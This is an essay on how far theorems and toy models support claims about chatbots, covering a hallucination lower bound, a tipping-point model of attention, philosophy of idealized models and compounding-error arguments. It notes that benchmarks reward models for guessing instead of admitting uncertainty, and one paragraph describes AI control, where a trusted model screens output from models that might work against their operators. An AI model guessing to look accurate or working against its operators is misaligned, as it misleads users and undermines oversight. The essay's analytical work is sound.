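# When formal toy models justify empirical claims about language models

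## Theorems, toy models and trained language models

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing to assign probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Their behaviour is hard to predict because it depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, so writers sometimes use a theorem to support claims about what a chatbot will or won't do. The theorem is nearly always about something simpler than the chatbot, such as an idealized learner, a short set of equations, or a statement that a computer has checked line by line. Even when the proof is flawless, what the theorem shows about the chatbot is a separate question.

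In a typical example from the library blog of the Illinois Institute of Technology, *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, McKissock (2025) writes that hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence, are mathematically inevitable and not something better engineering can simply solve. The post's footnotes lead to a *Computerworld* news article and the research behind it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the errors of a certain kind of language model. Yet OpenAI, announcing the same research in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), lists the inevitability of hallucinations among common misconceptions, arguing that a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. Neither McKissock nor OpenAI disputes the proof, but they differ over what justifies moving from a theorem about one system to a claim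 about another.

### A theorem is a conditional

Mathematicians have had an exact definition of proof for about a century. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates David Hilbert's version, in which a proof is a finite sequence of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". The last statement is the theorem. In practice, a theorem also has its own assumptions, and it guarantees its conclusion only when they hold. If an assumption fails in a particular case, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that case.

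The hallucination bound is a good specimen. Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible strings and divide it into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. A base model, meaning a model fresh from its first stage of training on raw text, is for their purposes just a probability distribution over these strings. They assume that the training text contains no errors. Then they set the model an artificial exam. Half the exam strings come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and the model passes a string as valid if it gives that string a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share of strings it sorts wrongly (the letters stand for "Is it valid?") and $\mathrm{err}$ for the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text. For any error-free training distribution and any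 base model,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability the model gives to the strings it passes and the probability those strings have in the training distribution.

For birthdays, the middle term is tiny because wrong dates outnumber the right one by 364 to 1. If somebody's birthday never occurs in the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from a wrong one, so the exam error is large. If $\delta$ is small, the model must then produce false birthdays. Kalai and colleagues also derive the rule of thumb that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

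The bound holds for "any base model", which includes models that never make an error. Kalai and colleagues mention one that answers "I don't know" to everything. Suppose "I don't know" makes up a share $q$ of the training text. In the exam, the model accepts only that string, so it correctly rejects every error but wrongly rejects every other valid string. Those wrongly rejected strings make up $(1-q)/2$ of the exam, which the bound doubles to $1-q$. But $\delta$ is also $1-q$, because the model puts all its probability on a string whose share of the training text is $q$. The two terms cancel, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at least $-|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. This is true but uninformative, since an error rate can never be negative.

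The inequality therefore predicts hallucination only for models with a small $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that pretraining, the first stage of training, keeps $\delta$ small. Their argument supplies a bridge premise, an empirical statement that the real system meets a theorem's conditions or misses them in ways that don't affect the conclusion.

Applying the theorem to a chatbot requires another bridge premise, because companies train base models further before release, and this post-training can teach a model to abstain. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The two models were right about equally often (22% and 24%), so nearly all of the difference in errors came from how often they guessed. Kalai and colleagues expect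 hallucinations to survive post-training for a different reason, which is that most benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a mistake, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. A later version in *Nature* makes this point in its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). People could change the benchmarks. McKissock's advice to check a chatbot's facts is still sound, but this theorem doesn't show that a chatbot's hallucinations are inevitable.

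The other common quantifier is "there exists", and its position in a sentence affects how strong the claim is. "For every chatbot there exists a question that it gets wrong" is a weak claim, since the question may differ between chatbots and may be one no user would ask. "There exists a question that every chatbot gets wrong" is much stronger. Neither sentence gives the frequency of wrong answers, which is usually what a user wants to know.

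### Toy models

The hallucination bound assumes unusually little about the network, since it holds for any probability distribution. Many other theorems that writers apply to language models concern a toy model. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) uses the term neutrally for strongly idealized models that represent only a handful of causal factors and refer to a real phenomenon. It draws no sharp line between toy models and other models. An idealization can leave something out, as a model of a pendulum leaves out its colour, or it can distort, as economists do when they assume perfectly rational agents. Either way, the modeller asserts something literally false about the target, the real system being modelled, but gains a model that a person can grasp as a whole.

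Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model embedded if it is a simple case of a well-confirmed theory. Their example is the Sun with a single planet. The model leaves out every other body in the solar system, but it follows Newton's laws, and a short calculation from those laws gives an approximately elliptical orbit. Anyone who doubts that the omissions are harmless can add the other planets, because the same theory covers them.

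An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put agents of two colours at random on a grid and let each one move to an empty spot if the share of its neighbours with its colour was below a threshold, for example about 30%. After a few rounds the grid separated into blocks of one colour, even though no agent demanded a segregated neighbourhood. The model shows how segregation could come about without strongly racist attitudes, but not that Chicago's did, since the residents of Chicago never started from a random arrangement and could not all move whenever they liked. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that some autonomous models yield only this how-possibly understanding, while embedded models can, under certain conditions, explain how something actually happens.

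They also discuss a model in which traders exchange money as gas molecules exchange energy when they collide. It reproduces some qualitative features of real income distributions, and its equations come from statistical mechanics, which physicists have confirmed many times. They still classify the model as autonomous, because nobody has confirmed statistical mechanics as a theory of economies.

Most toy models of chatbot behaviour are closer to Schelling's grid than to the Sun with one planet, and those that borrow their equations from physics are closer still to the gas of traders. A one-layer network resembles the Sun with one planet in that engineers know exactly which equations it computes. But Newton's laws, together with the masses and the starting positions and velocities, fix the orbit, whereas a network's equations fix no particular behaviour until training has set the numbers in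 them. No well-confirmed theory predicts in detail what those numbers will be.

Philosophers disagree about how worrying this is. Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, argues that toy models pose no special puzzle, because a model can represent its target accurately without resembling it, and a simple model trades precision for generality. Even on this view, a toy model is a poor source of exact numbers. Hangleiter (2014), in *When scientists play*, goes further by defining toy models as those scientists construct to learn qualitatively how the model behaves, not to predict a target quantitatively.

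The term "toy model" has taken on a wider meaning in AI. In the February 2026 post *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, the researcher Ziming Liu points out that physicists must take their data from nature, whereas AI researchers can design theirs. An AI researcher can therefore choose a simple or complex network and, independently, simple or complex data.

| Data | Network | Liu's example |
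|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | A minimal study of how sparse attention (a network's concentration on a few inputs) emerges in training |
| Simple | Complex | Zeyuan Zhu's *Physics of LLMs*, which pairs real language models with carefully controlled tasks |
| Complex | Simple | Fitting a network with a built-in symmetry to data, to test whether the data have that symmetry |
| Complex | Complex | An image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs |

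Liu counts everything except a complex network on complex data as a toy. This definition is looser than the philosophers' because it includes experiments on full-sized language models with simple data, even though nobody fully understands those models. Theorems mostly concern simple networks on simple data, because proofs require strong simplifying assumptions about both. Liu also describes how moving from such a toy to a real model can go wrong. The image generator in the table showed an intriguing effect, which a student reproduced with a small network and two-dimensional data. It remained unclear whether the same mechanism was at work, and the measure the student had developed on the toy failed to transfer. Liu recommends building a series of systems between the toy and the real model, changing one feature at a time.

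### Inside a trained language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer lets every position collect information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then transforms the result at each position separately.

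Attention is a weighted average. From each token's vector the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas (2026), in *Everything in its right place*, write the standard formula for the output at position $i$ as

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}\; v_j ,$$

where $d$ is the dimension of these vectors. A token whose key matches the query well gets a large weight. The formula itself takes no account of word order, so designers add a separate code for position. One unit that carries out this calculation is an attention head, and a layer normally has many.

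The model's weights are the numbers that define all these operations. They start out random. In training, the model predicts the next token at each point in a stretch of text, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

At the top of the stack the model produces one score, a logit $z_i$, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

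$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The operator sets the temperature $T$. If there are only two possible tokens and their logits differ by 1, the more likely one has a probability of 73% at $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$ and 62% at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%. At any positive temperature, every token has a nonzero probability unless the software excludes unlikely ones, as many deployed systems do. The program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive generation.

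In October 2026, Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reported on a toy model of this loop by the physicist Neil Johnson and the doctoral student Frank Yingjie Huo. A year and a half earlier, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), Johnson and Huo had derived an exact formula for the step at which a single attention head switches from good output to bad. In the version in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), one vector, $B$, stands for acceptable output and another, $D$, for undesirable output, and the head favours $B$ at first. Each $B$ that it produces joins the context. If $B \cdot D$ exceeds $B \cdot B$, every repetition of $B$ pulls the context towards $D$, and the output flips after a computable number of steps, whereas it never flips if $B \cdot D$ is smaller.

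*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the calculation to many layers under drastic idealizations. It drops the position code, replaces the learned transformations with ones that change nothing, and keeps one effective head per layer. It nonetheless reports good agreement with models of 124 million to 12 billion parameters, with nothing tuned to the individual model. This is real evidence, and more than most toy models can offer, but it concerns base models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-12B. Commercial chatbots go through extensive post-training aimed at the outputs that $D$ represents, so the formula needs to be tested separately on them.

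### Dynamical systems, control theory and proof assistants

Dynamical systems theory studies how a state changes over time under a fixed rule, especially where it ends up in the long run. *Chaos in reason* (2026) treats autoregressive generation as a point moving in discrete steps through a high-dimensional space. The theory's theorems are harder to borrow than its vocabulary. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) writes the state of an AI agent as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, \xi_t)$, with an input $u_t$ and random noise $\xi_t$, but labels its account of the long-run behaviour "not a theorem", because its authors have no access to a deployed system's true states or to the rule that updates them.

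Control theory studies systems with an input that somebody can choose. It covers which states the input can bring the system to, and how to use measurements to adjust the input so that the system stays on target when disturbed, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. For a language model, that input is usually the prompt.

"AI control" is the branch of AI safety concerned with getting useful work out of models that might be working against their operators. For example, a weaker but trusted model can screen the output and pass anything suspicious to a person. A researcher can design such oversight without control theory, and the shared word "control" doesn't make a theorem about steering a linear system relevant to it.

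Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a proof, which must be written precisely enough for a machine to verify. Lean is the best known. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) write in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that, to be accepted, a proof must compile without added axioms or the keyword "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a step they have not yet proved.

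## The argument from a theorem to a prediction

Whether a mathematician has checked a proof by hand or in Lean, it takes the same argument to get from the theorem to a prediction about a chatbot:

1. If assumptions A hold, then C follows. (Somebody has proved this.)
2. Each term in A and C names something that one can measure in the target.
3. The target satisfies A, or departs from A in ways that leave C standing.
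4. Therefore, expect C in the target.

Line 3 is the bridge premise. Line 2 needs a name too, and "measurement premise" will do.

In Johnson and Huo's tipping-point formula for a single attention head, A includes the condition that $B \cdot D$ exceeds $B \cdot B$, and C is the flip from good output to bad. Algebra proves "if A, then C". But to apply the formula to a commercial chatbot, someone has to choose which of its vectors is $D$, the undesirable output. The chatbot has many layers, and "undesirable" covers insults, bad medical advice and instructions for making weapons, whose vectors may point in different directions. Two sensible choices of $D$ could put $B \cdot D$ on opposite sides of $B \cdot B$, and the formula would then predict both that the chatbot flips and that it never does. In that case, the measurement premise would fail. The bridge premise would be that the chatbot's other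 heads, position code and post-training don't affect whether or when it flips.

The proof supports only the first line, that C follows from A. The theorem and its proof are the same whether or not a chatbot satisfies A, so finding out whether a particular chatbot does requires measurement. Checking the proof in Lean makes the first line more certain but adds no support for the other premises.

Mathematicians can sometimes make the bridge premise easier to satisfy by proving a version of the theorem for systems that meet A only approximately. The hallucination bound allows for such systems through its miscalibration term $\delta$, but applying the bound to a particular model still requires estimating $\delta$ for that model.

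### Toulmin's names for the parts

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), gave names to the parts of everyday arguments like this one. His example concerns a man called Harry, and it lines up well with McKissock's claim that hallucinations are inevitable:

| Part | Toulmin's example | The claim about hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Harry was born in Bermuda | Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on the errors of base models |
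| Claim | Harry is a British subject | Chatbots will go on hallucinating |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | What holds for a well-calibrated base model holds for a chatbot |
| Backing | The nationality statutes | Measurements of calibration and abstention in released chatbots |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Inevitably |
| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were aliens | Unless post-training has taught the chatbot to decline when unsure |

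The warrant is the reason for moving from the evidence to the claim, here the bridge premise. The proof belongs with the grounds. It cannot serve as backing, because a proof about base models cannot support a statement about what post-training leaves unchanged, but people easily mistake it for backing because it is the most solid part of the argument. With the phrase "mathematically inevitable", McKissock attaches the certainty of the grounds to the claim. The qualifier should depend on the weakest part of the argument, here a warrant that the post never states.

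### How strong a conclusion

Someone who cites a theorem may want to conclude that C is worth looking for in the target, that C is now more probable, or that C will definitely happen. These conclusions require very different amounts of support.

To make C worth testing, a writer needs the theorem and the measurement premise, since nobody can test for something they can't measure. The toy then provides a how-possibly explanation, which shows how a behaviour could come about. A how-actually explanation identifies what does produce it. Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, traces the term "how-possibly explanation" to the philosopher William Dray, who used it for events that people had previously thought impossible. Fumagalli applies it to any attempt to identify possible causes. Such explanations are easy to construct, because a few equations can reproduce almost any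 behaviour of a chatbot. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, in a passage that Fumagalli quotes, holds that someone who has only used a model to formulate a hypothesis has not yet learned anything from it.

The result makes C more probable only if it would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. The next subsection quantifies this.

To establish C, a writer needs evidence from the target for every premise, plus a theory of the target good enough to show that any departures from A are harmless. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) gives a successful example, in which a structural engineer calculates the strength of a new design from a theory that already covers structures of that kind. The calculation can stand in for a physical test because the theory is true of the real structure. No such theory exists yet for language models. The requirement also gets harder to meet with each assumption.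 If a theorem has five assumptions and an engineer is 95% sure of each, the probability that all five hold could be as low as 75%.

Accurate predictions alone do not show that the toy model has the mechanism right. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, point out that the best Earth-centred models of the heavens predicted the motions of the planets to several significant figures. Likewise, the good fit of Johnson and Huo's many-layer calculation is a better reason to use it for forecasts about base models than to believe that the models' attention heads behave as it assumes.

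Sugden also distinguishes three patterns of reasoning that people confuse. Suppose a cause F produces a phenomenon R in a model. In prediction, one finds F in the real world and expects R. In explanation, one finds both and concludes that F produced R. In abduction, one finds R and infers that F is at work. The four-line argument above is a prediction, but writers on chatbots often reason by abduction. They argue, for example, that because a chatbot turned hostile after forty messages, the drift in the toy model must be happening inside it. That inference is only as strong as the case against other causes, such as the user having provoked the chatbot in earlier messages.

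### A Bayesian example

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a certain mechanism drives some behaviour of a chatbot, and let $E$ be the event that a toy model of the chatbot yields that behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $H$ after one learns $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)} .$$

Suppose that $H$ starts with a probability of 0.2, and that the toy yields the behaviour with probability 0.8 if $H$ is true and 0.6 if it is false. Then

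$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.64} = 0.25 .$$

The toy behaved as expected under the hypothesis, and the probability of $H$ rose by five points. If the probability of the toy's success when $H$ is false were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the denominator would fall to 0.24 and the probability of $H$ would rise to 0.67. The larger increase comes entirely from the success being less likely if $H$ is false.

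Papers that present a toy model seldom estimate this second figure, and there is often reason to think it is high. A modeller can make the attention head flip by setting $B \cdot D$ above $B \cdot B$, or keep it good by setting $B \cdot D$ below. If the modeller could have built the toy to show either result, and chose without looking at the chatbot, then the toy was about as likely to show the behaviour whether or not $H$ is true, so its success is almost no evidence for $H$. Sugden is similarly suspicious of ad hoc models in economics, whose assumptions look as if somebody "cobbled together" a route to a result they had already picked.

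Even a discriminating toy model loses much of its value as evidence if the modeller tries many designs and publishes one that works. Suppose each design has a 0.8 chance of showing the behaviour if $H$ is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false, and the modeller tries ten independent designs. If $H$ is true, at least one will almost certainly work. If $H$ is false, the chance that at least one works is still $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. A reader who knows that ten designs were tried should raise the probability of $H$ from 0.2 to only 0.28, but a reader who knows only about the published one will raise it to 0.67. The modeller can avoid this problem by fixing the design in advance, based on measurements of the target, and then doing the calculation.

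Treating the theorem as $E$ raises a problem, because a theorem is a logical truth and holds whether or not $H$ does. A perfect reasoner would have given it a probability of 1 from the start, so both conditional probabilities in Bayes' rule would equal 1 and the probability of $H$ would stay at 0.2. McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a version of this objection in 2025 against philosophers who treat agreement between models as confirmation. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers, unlike perfect reasoners, don't know what follows from their assumptions until they derive it, so a derivation can rationally change what they believe.

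The reply is sound but limited. For predictions about a chatbot, a contingent fact is more useful evidence, namely that somebody measured certain features of the chatbot, built a toy model with those features, and found that the model behaved in a certain way. The figures 0.8 and 0.1 make sense as probabilities of that fact.

A theorem does put one constraint on belief by itself. If A implies C, then

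$$P(C) \geq P(A) .$$

If assumptions A imply conclusion C, anyone who is 70% sure that a chatbot satisfies A must be at least 70% sure of C. That 70% comes entirely from evidence about the chatbot. If A contains an idealization, $P(A)$ is zero, so the theorem only requires $P(C)$ to be at least zero. Toy models normally contain idealizations, so the whole argument depends on the claim that C still holds despite the chatbot's departures from A.

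### What false assumptions can teach

Philosophers have argued about this mostly over two models from economics, Schelling's segregation grid and George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for used cars. In Akerlof's market, the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality $x$ is worth $x$ to its seller and $1.5x$ to a buyer, but only the seller knows $x$. At a price $p$, only cars of quality below $p$ are for sale. Their average quality is $p/2$, so a buyer expects a car worth $0.75p$ and refuses to pay $p$. This happens at every price, so no car is sold, even though every car is worth more to the buyers than to the sellers.

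Real used cars do sell, so it is unclear what Akerlof has shown about them. One option is to write every unrealistic assumption into the claim as a condition. Sugden tries this with Schelling's model and gets the claim that if people lived on checkerboards, came in just two colours, and so on through all the model's properties, then cities would be segregated. Sugden observes that this "is not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem", which is where the argument started.

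Another way to justify the prediction goes back to John Stuart Mill, who held that social causes add together as forces do in physics. If so, a cause that has some effect in a simple model has the same effect when other causes are present. Sugden sees no good reason to believe this of economies, and we have a specific reason to disbelieve it of transformers. The attention weights at a position always sum to one, so adding a token to the context changes the weights of all the others, and the effect of a sentence in a prompt therefore depends on the rest of the prompt.

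Sugden's own answer is that the model must be credible. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Detroit and Buffalo will expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. On this view, Schelling's checkerboards are additional, imaginary cities. We can reason from them to real cities to the extent that we can believe such cities could exist, much as readers of a realistic novel can learn from characters who never lived. The model's assumptions have to fit together and fit what people know about causes in the real world. Schelling's assumptions do, since psychological evidence and common experience both suggest that many people have mild preferences about their neighbours.

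This is hard to extend to language models. People who judge Schelling's or Akerlof's model have lived in cities and bought things from strangers, but nobody has comparable experience of the inside of a network with 12 billion parameters. The feeling that a toy model of such a network is plausible is therefore weak evidence for it.

Grüne-Yanoff defends a more limited kind of learning. On his definition, a minimal model need not resemble any real system, but it can still justify a change of confidence in a claim that something is necessary or impossible. For example, Schelling's grid gives anyone who thought that segregation requires strong racism a reason to doubt it. *No Learning from Minimal Models* (Fumagalli 2015) denies this. It argues that defenders of minimal models have not explained which properties of the models let us learn from them, and that a person can't learn about a real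 target from such a model without adding information or presuppositions about that target. If the grid were unlike any city, what happens on it would not be a counterexample to a claim about cities. According to Fumagalli, Grüne-Yanoff also agrees that supporting a hypothesis about a particular real situation takes empirical information. Casini's *Not-so-minimal Models* uses two simulations of asset prices to argue that simple models can go beyond possibilities and explain real events if they are externally valid, which means that the bridge premise is true.

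Fumagalli's argument is the stronger one for predictions about a particular chatbot, but toy models are still very useful for refuting claims about every network. For example, a single tiny network that learned to add when trained only to predict the next token would refute the claim that no network trained that way could do so. This refutation needs no bridge premise, because the tiny network is one of the networks the claim is about. It would not show whether any commercial chatbot adds in the same way.

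Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, offer a different reason why a highly simplified model can explain how real systems behave. They argue that the explanation comes from showing that a whole class of systems will have the same large-scale behaviour because the details that distinguish them are irrelevant, rather than from features the model shares with real systems. Physicists call this universality. For example, different fluids follow the same power laws near their critical points although their molecules have little in common. Physicists can derive this by averaging out the small-scale details step by step until the differences disappear. They can then study the shared behaviour in the simplest member of the class.

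Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, objects that Batterman and Rice's account may amount to the view it rejects, because belonging to the same class is itself something that the model and the real system have in common. Lange also objects that the account can't explain why the model explains the real system and not the other way round. McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange misidentifies what is to be explained, because he looks for an explanatory relation between one model and one target, while Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many different systems.

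Universality would be an excellent bridge premise if someone could demonstrate it, whoever is right about explanation. For language models, that would mean showing that architecture, training data and post-training make no difference to the behaviour in question. Johnson and Huo report that one formula fits base models that differ a hundredfold in size. This makes universality a more attractive hypothesis, at least among base models, but it doesn't demonstrate that those details are irrelevant.

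Luczak questions whether a toy needs a target at all. In *Talk about toy models* (Luczak, 2017), the main example is the Kac ring, an arrangement of $N$ balls in a circle with markers on $n$ of the gaps between them. At each step every ball moves one place clockwise, and it changes colour between white and black if it passes a marker. Assume that a ball's colour has nothing to do with whether a marker lies ahead of it. Then the surplus of one colour shrinks at every step by the factor

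$$1 - \frac{2n}{N} .$$

For 1,000 balls, all white at first, and 100 markers, the assumption of independence implies that the surplus of white falls to about 11% after ten steps and then fades towards zero. This forecast is sensible for the short run but completely wrong for the long run, because after 2,000 steps every ball has passed every marker exactly twice and all the balls are white again.

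Physicists use the ring of coloured balls to see how a method of reasoning succeeds and fails in a case where they know the exact answer, not to describe a gas literally. *Toys as tools for good science* (Luczak, 2023) connects representation with the intentions of the person using the model. If that is right, a researcher may build a toy purely to try out a method, and a later writer may cite it as a representation of ChatGPT. The later writer must then supply the measurement premise and the bridge premise, which the original researcher did not need.

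### Robustness analysis

A modeller who knows that an assumption is false can replace it and see whether the result survives. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, turned this into a method of treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and called a result on which the models agree a robust theorem.

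Levins's example of a robust theorem is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. It came out of three models, one with a few distinct environments, one with a continuous range of them, and one that added simple genetics. The example of a fragile theorem is that a species with a higher intrinsic growth rate $r$ has a smaller average population. Levins notes that this can be derived from the logistic equation, in which a population $x$ grows towards the capacity $K$ of its environment, but that one extra term for outside predators can reverse it:

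$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K} - p x .$$

The population now settles at $x = K(1 - p/r)$, where the right-hand side is zero, and this level increases with $r$. With $K = 1000$ and $p = 0.1$, a growth rate of 0.2 gives 500 animals and a growth rate of 0.5 gives 800. Levins concludes that nobody can assert the fragile theorem as a biological fact.

Lehtinen works through a better-known case, the Volterra principle. If prey $x$ and predators $y$ follow the equations

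$$\dot{x} = \alpha x - \beta x y, \qquad \dot{y} = -\gamma y + \delta x y ,$$

then both populations can hold steady at $x = \gamma/\delta$ and $y = \alpha/\beta$ (this $\delta$ has nothing to do with miscalibration). A poison that kills a fraction $b$ of each species per unit of time lowers $\alpha$ by $b$ and raises $\gamma$ by $b$. The steady number of prey goes up and the number of predators goes down. The equations assume that prey can't hide, but later modellers let them hide and got the same result. By Lehtinen's rules, deriving a result without some assumption shows that the result doesn't need it, and this justifies more confidence that the result depends on what remains. Here, the chief thing that remains is the coupling between the species, in which predators slow the growth of prey and prey speed the growth of predators.

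Such tests are most useful for what Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) call tractability assumptions, which a modeller makes only to get the mathematics to work. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism of interest. In Johnson and Huo's many-layer calculation, keeping one effective head per layer is a tractability assumption, while the feedback of output into the context is a substantial one. A robustness analysis would put back the other heads, then the position code, then the learned transformations, and check the tipping point after each change. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that most refinement of models in economics is robustness analysis of this kind, because economists can rarely tell in advance which idealizations are harmful.

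Critics doubt that a result's robustness is evidence about the world. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober called it a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied that robust theorems are confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence for them. Lehtinen concedes more to the critics. A modeller who lets the prey hide in the model learns what the result depends on within a family of models. The modeller also needs evidence that real fish populations interact as the equations assume to learn anything about the fish in the Adriatic, whose predators multiplied during a war.

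The models that Levins called "independent lies" are also less independent than the phrase implies. Margherita Harris has argued that because every model in the family contains the same core, a modeller who gets the result from one already partly expects it from the next. Jonah Schupbach tried to avoid the problem by treating each new model as a way to eliminate a rival explanation of the result. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) sets out the limits of that approach when the results come from models.

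Akerlof's market shows how varying a model can be combined with knowledge from outside it. If a car is worth 2.5 times its quality to a buyer, instead of 1.5 times, every car sells. At a price of 2, every seller is willing to sell, the average quality is 1, and a buyer expects to get something worth 2.5. The market collapses with any multiplier up to 2, but not above that. Sugden thinks nobody should object to the figure of 1.5, and for used cars that seems right, since few buyers value a car at more than double what it is worth to its owner. But this is a fact about car buyers, which varying the model can't reveal.

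Varying some assumptions also doesn't test the ones that stay fixed. If ten toy models of a chatbot all assume that its errors at different steps are independent, they will all imply that errors compound, but their agreement is no evidence that the errors are independent.

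## Assumptions that decide the answer: compounding errors and model collapse

The best-known claim that a chatbot's errors compound comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, at the time Meta's chief AI scientist. In 2023 LeCun called autoregressive language models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes" and gave a very short argument. Picture all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token leaves the smaller tree with probability $e$, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

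$$(1-e)^n .$$

At $e = 1\%$, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $0.99^n$. That is about 50% for 69 tokens, 37% for 100 tokens, and 0.004% for 1,000 tokens, or about a page and a half. LeCun granted that training can reduce $e$, but held that nobody can remove the problem without giving up autoregressive generation.

The algebra is right, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt an assumption. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

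Suppose first that the error rate varies and equals $e_t$ at position $t$, so the answer is correct with probability $(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$. As the answer gets longer, this product shrinks to zero if the rates add up to infinity, but levels off above zero if their sum is finite. With $e_t = 0.01/t^2$, an answer of any length is correct with a probability of at least 98.3%. If the rate rises along the answer, accuracy falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts.

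Dependence between errors matters just as much. Suppose half the questions a chatbot gets are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per token, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.9%. The average is still 1%, and LeCun's formula gives a 500-token answer a 0.7% chance of being correct. The actual chance is 30%, because the errors are concentrated in the answers to hard questions and most answers to easy ones contain none.

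### Errors that can be undone

Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on what counts as one. Suppose a chatbot has to multiply 17 by 24, writes "398", and then adds "no, 408", which is right. If the tree of correct answers contains every text that ends with the right number, the chatbot never left the tree, since a correct ending was still possible after "398". Nothing can leave this tree and return, so the no-recovery assumption is true by definition. But $e$ is then the chance of a mistake that no later text could repair, and counting wrong tokens doesn't measure that. If "398" does count as leaving the tree, counting wrong tokens does measure $e$, but the chatbot recovered. LeCun's formula forecasts disaster only if it combines the large $e$ of the second definition with the irreversibility of the first. No single quantity has both properties, so the measurement premise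 fails.

A toy model with three states keeps the two apart. The text starts out clean. At each step it becomes contaminated with probability 0.01. A contaminated text returns to clean with probability 0.2 per step, fails for good with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays contaminated. Each contamination therefore ends in recovery 20 times out of 21, and on average it takes 21 errors to produce one failure. Errors come about 105 steps apart (100 clean steps and roughly five contaminated ones), so the average time to failure is 2,200 steps. For the half-life, write the transitions between the two states that the text can still leave as a matrix:

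$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0.20 & 0.79 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its larger eigenvalue is 0.9995445, so in the long run each step multiplies the chance of not having failed by that number. The chance halves about every 1,520 steps, compared with every 69 in LeCun's formula, although the error rate is 1% in both.

The verdict also depends on what one means by success:

| Steps | No error ever | Clean at the end | Not yet failed |
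|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% | 64% |

LeCun's formula gives the values in the "no error ever" column, which recovery does not change. That column is the right one for an agent that sends each message to customers immediately. For an agent that writes a program and hands it over at the end, an error along the way delays the work but may do no other harm.

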